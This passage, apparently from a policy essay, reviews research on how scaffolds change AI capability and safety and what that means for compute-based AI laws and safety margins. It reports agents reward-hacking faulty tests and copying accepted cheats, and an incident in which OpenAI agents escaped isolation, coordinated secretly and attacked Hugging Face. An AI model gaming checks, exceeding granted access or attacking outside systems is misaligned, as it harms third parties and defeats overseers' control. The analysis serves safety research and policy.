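A scaffold could also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with six models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The questions came from four benchmarks, which measure social bias, how often a model repeats common falsehoods, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 evaluations and analysed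 60,112 after removing faulty records.

| Set-up | How the model answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | In a loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls work on parts of the question, and a final call combines the results | 68.6% |

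Only the map-reduce scaffold made a large difference, and much of that may come from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split one into parts, the model calls for those parts usually did not include the answer options.

In a smaller experiment with 220 questions and five models, the models' score on the same sycophancy questions rose from 33.7% to 53.3% when they answered in their own words instead of choosing an option. Adding a scaffold without changing the format had almost no effect. The overall score stayed at 70.2% for multiple choice and went from 76.6% to 76.1% for free answers. This scaffold gave every call the whole question, so the experiment does not prove that the missing options explain the entire drop with map-reduce. Gringras also scored the two formats by different methods, which may account for part of the difference between them.

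The averages conceal large effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Developers therefore cannot assume that a scaffold safe with one model will be safe with another.

These tests give an agent little chance to do anything harmful. The ReAct scaffold had no access to the web or anyone's files, and the models used its tools in only about a quarter of runs. The results are good evidence that extra calls do not, on average, make a model's answers to such questions much less safe, but weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has real access and a reason to break a rule. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for agents in physical settings, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

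### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a reason to break a rule. The agents had to write short programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

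OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In a team, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the share that cheated from 9% to 86%.

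Having many agents was not enough to cause this. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. In networks where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An accepted cheat could show an agent how to cheat and also suggest that cheating is allowed. To test the second effect alone, Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without seeing an example, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. These agents already knew how to cheat, so the sentence made them more willing to cheat, not more able. Seeing an example also increased cheating, from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, even with no sign of who had written the working cheat or whether it had passed.

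Most of the effect depended on text in the prompt and disappears without it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the same situation. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The other models must therefore have had a tendency to cheat under these conditions that training had not removed, and the team's record revealed that tendency rather than creating it. Which models have the tendency may vary with the set-up. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

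Other evidence suggests teammates usually matter less. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three, each agent with its own impossible programming task. A scripted fourth member either said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem, or stayed silent. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of the agents cheated. A cheating teammate raised this only to 66.2%, and an honest one lowered it to 55.7%.

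The two results are compatible. Ozer and colleagues told the agents that their three previous attempts had failed, and most of them cheated without any encouragement, so cheating had less room to increase. Their teammate also only described what it had done, whereas Vaid's agents saw working code with an official label. Ozer and colleagues found that teammates mattered only for models that "had not yet decided", meaning those that cheated only some of the time.

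Gringras's and Vaid's findings are also compatible, because they tested different changes. Gringras changed how many calls a scaffold made and how it connected them, while keeping the content of the questions mostly the same. Vaid changed what the agents read about the rules and about one another. A safety test that runs each agent alone would miss this influence, so Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during tests.

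Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a flaw in the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so other agents found false proofs when they searched it for useful techniques. The library served the same purpose as Vaid's record of accepted work.

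### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents misbehaving as a group began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that required them to break into software in a specified way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

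Because of a fault in the benchmark, many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the specified way. They looked instead for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a cheat, and this search led to the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined in.

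METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar capability probably would not have reached, though it says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that informed the rest, which an agent working alone could not have done. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

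The case also shows that a capable enough agent can gain access that its scaffold did not grant. OpenAI had not permitted these agents to contact one another or use the open internet, but they found ways to do both. A developer therefore cannot treat a restricted set of tools as a fixed limit.

It is less clear whether the group created the disposition to attack. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. If so, the agents that joined were more inclined to misbehave than the average agent from the start. Training may also have contributed. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and several researchers said that the models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May.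 This suggests that the arrangement revealed a tendency and then made it far more damaging.

A controlled experiment would run copies of one model in a sealed environment and randomly choose which copies could communicate. Both groups would have the same budgets and the same set of tasks, with half the copies in each group assigned solvable tasks and half impossible ones. If isolated copies with impossible tasks tried to attack outside systems about as often as connected copies did, then working together mainly added ability. If only connected copies tried, then the disposition to attack depended on working together. Repeating the test with an older model would show whether the tendency came with newer training.

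METR could not run such a test on the main model in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and OpenAI deactivated it afterward. METR instead based its account on about 1,300 transcripts. Most were too long for its three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. A comparison is still possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

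## What each view implies for rules set on models

A model-level rule is a legal or company restriction that depends on properties of the model itself, such as how much computation its training took or how well it did in tests. It usually applies before release, so if a later scaffold makes the model dangerous, the rule may have allowed its release based on evidence that is now out of date.

### Laws that count training compute

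The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, so a scaffold is part of the system. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which include testing them and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with "systemic risk". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that a model has this status if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

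A scaffold adds nothing to that count. Suppose a model's training took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, roughly the estimate for LATS on programming problems, would make it perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its legal count would still be 2 × 10²⁴. The example overstates the problem somewhat, because Davidson and colleagues point out that extra training tends to improve a model at most things, whereas many enhancements help in only one domain.

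The Commission's power to designate models could close this gap. The criteria in an annex to the Act include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so a new scaffold could in principle bring a smaller model under the strict rules. But someone at the Commission would first have to notice the scaffold and argue for designating the model.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They set out when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training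 compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission expects few companies to cross this line, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances" (*General FAQ*). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the duties of modifiers who do become providers cover only the modification. It also states that the threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose further training always counts as work on the same model.

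A modification can change a model a great deal while using far less than a third of its original training compute. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the most compute-intensive techniques needed about 10% of that amount, and most needed less than 1%. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for training a model to follow instructions, needed 0.31%. It improved instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, although it did not improve performance on many other language tasks. Some developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, so a company that heavily retrains another's model might exceed a third, but one that only writes a scaffold never will, even if the scaffold greatly changes what the model can do.

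Companies that write scaffolds do have other duties. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model's developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds it into a product is responsible for the resulting system. Most of the rules for systems depend on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants, for example, is "high-risk" under the Act whichever model it uses. Software added later can therefore change a system's status by giving it a new purpose, but not just by making it more capable. A scaffold that greatly improved a model's hacking would not fall under any of the listed high-risk uses.

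California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, but adding a scaffold cannot turn a model below the threshold into a "frontier model". For models above it, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, so how much attention scaffolds get depends mostly on what each company decides to write. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more specific, requiring developers to test whether a model could be "combined with other software" in a way that made critical harm more likely. The governor signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's.

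### Codes and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to test models with scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning at least as good as a realistic attacker would use, and under conditions like those in which customers will run the model. They also agree to leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed and for later improvements. If a model gains access to new tools, or a company gives it much more computation per task, the company may have to update its risk report. A scaffold can therefore lead to a new assessment of whether the model's risks are acceptable, although under the Code it cannot change the model's legal category.

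The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets limits on dangerous capabilities and commits the company to testing with the "best presently-available scaffolds". It treats the result as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving. OpenAI may also need to test again when it launches a much more capable agent or releases a model's weights. Software that OpenAI adds can therefore change a model's status under the framework, but outsiders' software matters only if OpenAI learns of it and reassesses the model.

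The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to reassess its models thoroughly once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, even if it had not trained a larger model. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. The six-month figure is arbitrary, but the rule at least allows for test results going out of date while the weights stay the same.

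### Proposals to allow only tools

Some proposals would restrict what a system can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that nobody build AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three.

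A scaffold could easily change a system's status under this proposal. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without being very autonomous, and running it in a loop with shell access makes it more autonomous. If Herd is right that agency comes from the loop, the same weights could be legal in a chat window and illegal in a script, and regulators would have to police scripts to enforce the rule. If training instead supplies most of the skill at acting, developers could keep a model tool-like by not training it to act. METR's experiment gives this some support, since GPT-4 succeeded on only 5% of the agent tasks before post-training. But light fine-tuning may bring out such skills, so the restriction would be much easier to maintain for a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

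Aguirre also proposes limits on computation, both in training (10²⁷ operations) and while a system runs (10²⁰ operations a second). The second limit is unusual because it applies to the whole system, including the scaffold, but it is loose. If a very large model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token and produces 100 tokens a second, one copy uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A scaffold would have to run 500,000 copies at once to reach the limit.

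The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would regulate systems by both training compute and capability. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department has staff and rules. Adding a scaffold would not change whether a system meets that threshold. The bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A scaffold could determine whether a system meets this definition, since carrying out a plan requires tools.

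The bill's list of "precursor" traits is broader. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six listed traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

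Several of these traits appear mainly in agents. A model that can only return one answer does not automate a research programme, but a team of agents built on it might. Someone who wrote such a scaffold around a legal model could therefore create an illegal system. The implications for someone who had only the weights are less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level capabilities. Stan's account of the introduced bill gives a definition without that phrase. If the phrase were included, a model could count as superintelligent because of a scaffold that nobody had yet written, and courts would have to decide how much work a modification could take and still count as easy.

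Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which, if true, means the ban would cover systems already in use. This is a good objection to the breadth of the list, but a weaker one to judging systems by what they could do, since every pre-release test has to do that too.

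### What a rule would have to cover

If scaffolds create abilities, testing a model before release will miss some of what it can do inside a scaffold. Rules would then have to cover deployers, the people and companies that build and run agents. The rules could require deployers to test the complete agent, keep records of its actions, and get approval before connecting it to equipment such as a laboratory robot. The amount of compute used to train a model would be a poor guide to danger, because a modest model in an excellent scaffold could be more dangerous than a large one in a chat window.

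If scaffolds only expose what training put in, rules on models are enough, provided the developer's elicitation is strong, which is hard to check. A developer whose model fails a safety test may have to delay a product, so it has little reason to look hard for the highest score. A rule could require developers to publish how many attempts, tokens and scaffolds they used, try light fine-tuning, and show that the score had stopped rising, as Wei and colleagues recommend for hacking tests. Outside testers could repeat part of the work.

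Even on this view, deployers would need some rules, because no test of a model can show what people will later connect it to.

If ability belongs to the model and scaffold together, the test report has to name the scaffold and its version, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. Permission to release the model would depend on those conditions. Testing every pairing is impractical because 10 models and 20 scaffolds make 200 combinations, and people change their scaffolds constantly. A regulator could instead choose a fixed, varied set of scaffolds, test each model in all of them and use the highest score.

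The evidence suggests that a fairly small set of scaffolds could be enough to measure capability. In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the particular pairing of model and scaffold accounted for only about 4% of the variance in ability. A small set would be riskier for measuring behaviour, because the same map-reduce scaffold made one model's answers to sycophancy questions much safer and another's much less safe.

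### Working out a safety margin

A developer can allow for better scaffolds by adding a safety margin to the measured score. METR recommends one, partly because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and partly because malicious or reckless outsiders may do so, particularly if they steal the weights. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer" that brings in protective measures before a model reaches the level considered hazardous.

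Suppose a company will not release a model that could score 50% or more on a test of some dangerous ability. Its new model scores 30% in a plain loop. The rule is then

measured score + margin < limit.

The size of the margin decides the result. Earlier experiments give four candidates, each a difference in percentage points:

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Score with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
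| METR's more complex scaffolds for GPT-4 | 8 | 38% | Pass |
| Starace's widest gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7, with runs lost to service errors counted as failures | 14 | 44% | Pass |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, as METR measured it | 26 | 56% | Fail |
| Starace's widest gap for Opus 4.7, with those runs left out | 28 | 58% | Fail |

None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability, so a company that used one of their numbers would be guessing. METR thinks its own figure could be too low for this purpose. Developers have already trained their models hard on ordinary tasks, so there may be more easy improvements left on dangerous ones. The 8-point gain is also uncertain. Each of the two scores used to calculate it has a margin of error of 6 points, and if we treat those errors as independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Even with a 16-point gain,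 the model would score 46% and pass.

The 26-point allowance is right only if the company tests a model before training it to follow instructions and act, or if a thief could do that training. METR advises doing at least basic training of this kind before the test. The measured score will then include most of the improvement, so the allowance can be smaller.

The same is true of much of the 28 points, since the scaffold that did worst with Opus 4.7 had no search tool. Odds are a better way to apply that result to a model with a different starting score. The odds ratio of 4.1 between the best and worst scaffolds would take a model from 30% to 64%, which clearly fails. The odds ratio of 1.1 between the two scaffolds with equal tools would take it only to 32%. An attacker will have a search tool, so the company has to allow for one, which it can do by including the tool in the test. The margin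 then needs to cover only what the company could not try.

### Many people can write a scaffold

Even someone who believes that scaffolds create abilities has a strong practical reason to prefer laws on models, because far fewer people can train a large model than can write a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, which few organisations could have afforded. They put the cost of fine-tuning at less than 0.01% of the original training cost in some cases, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. Writing a scaffold may need no training at all, and anyone with a laptop can write one as short as mini-SWE-agent without telling the government.

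A regulator can visit every company that trains frontier models, but it cannot inspect every scaffold script, and a ban on certain scaffolds would do little to stop people willing to break it. So even if the scaffold supplies half of a dangerous ability, it makes sense to regulate the model, which few people can produce.

This argument settles where a rule should apply, but not how strict it should be. Someone who thinks scaffolds only expose abilities can accept a narrow margin after thorough testing. Someone who thinks scaffolds create abilities, but supports rules on models because nothing else is enforceable, has to judge a model by what other people might build around it later, so they would want a much wider margin for the same model with the same score.

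Rules on developers can also reach scaffold writers indirectly when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because every scaffold must send its prompts there. The developer can look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and test the model again when a better scaffold appears. If the new test reveals a danger, the developer can restrict the model for everyone the same day. An attacker can still evade these controls by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, or by spreading the requests over several companies' models. Rules could also apply directly to larger agent makers, such as Cursor, which are easy to find. Individuals running their own scaffolds on their own copies of the weights are the hardest to reach.

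### Weights that nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and run them on their own machines. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot recall the copies or see what scaffolds people use with them. A test result for an open model therefore has to remain valid for as long as anyone might want to misuse the model, while a result for a hosted model has to remain valid only until the next test.

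Suppose that improvements in the best available scaffold multiply the odds of success by 1.5 every year for the model that scored 30%. This rate is invented, and real gains may slow down or stop. The score would rise to 39% after one year, 49% after two and 59% after three. A company that hosted the model and tested it every six months would have time to restrict it before it crossed the 50% limit, which it could not do if it had published the weights. By the time the model crossed the limit, other models might be more dangerous anyway, depending on whether their developers had kept them restricted.

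If scaffolds only expose abilities, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can make up for much of the uncertainty by testing the model harder than a hosted one, including with the fine-tuning that an attacker could do. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to do as well as possible on biological tasks with web browsing and on hacking tasks with a coding environment. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its limit for high risk. If scaffolds create abilities, a test like this can't rule out that someone will later invent a new kind of scaffold that gives the model unexpected ones, and the developer can't recall the weights once they are published.

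Laws could try to cover copies of models that people have already downloaded. According to Reason, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it illegal to develop or possess a system with a precursor trait. If someone published a scaffold that turned an old open model into such a system, anyone who combined the two would break the law. Enforcing this against thousands of people with downloaded files, some of them abroad, would raise the same problem as banning scaffolds.

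### Harmless models that fail

Wide margins also stop models that no scaffold would have made dangerous. With a limit of 50% and a margin of 28 points, a model fails if it scores 22% or more. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that guessed every answer would fail. A rule with such a wide margin needs a test on which guessing scores close to zero.

How many harmless models it is worth blocking depends on the harm a dangerous one would do. Let q be the chance that a later scaffold takes a model past the limit, L the harm if the developer has released it, and B the benefit lost by blocking a model that would have stayed harmless. Blocking the model does more good than harm when

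qL > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B / (B + L).

If L is 19 times B, the threshold is 5%, and it would be reasonable to block up to 19 harmless models for each dangerous one. If L and B are equal, the threshold is 50%. A test of help with biological weapons should therefore have a wider margin than a test of writing spam. People who disagree about scaffolds will disagree about q, which nobody has measured. They may disagree just as much about B, especially for open weights. Much of the research on hidden abilities, for example, depended on weights that researchers could download and alter.

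The formula also assumes that blocking a model prevents the harm. It does not if people can already do as much damage with an older model in the same scaffolds. If both models score 30% in a plain loop and 45% in the best known scaffold, the new model would fail under a 28-point margin, but blocking it would protect nobody. If the scaffold raises only the new model to 45%, the case for a wide margin is much stronger.
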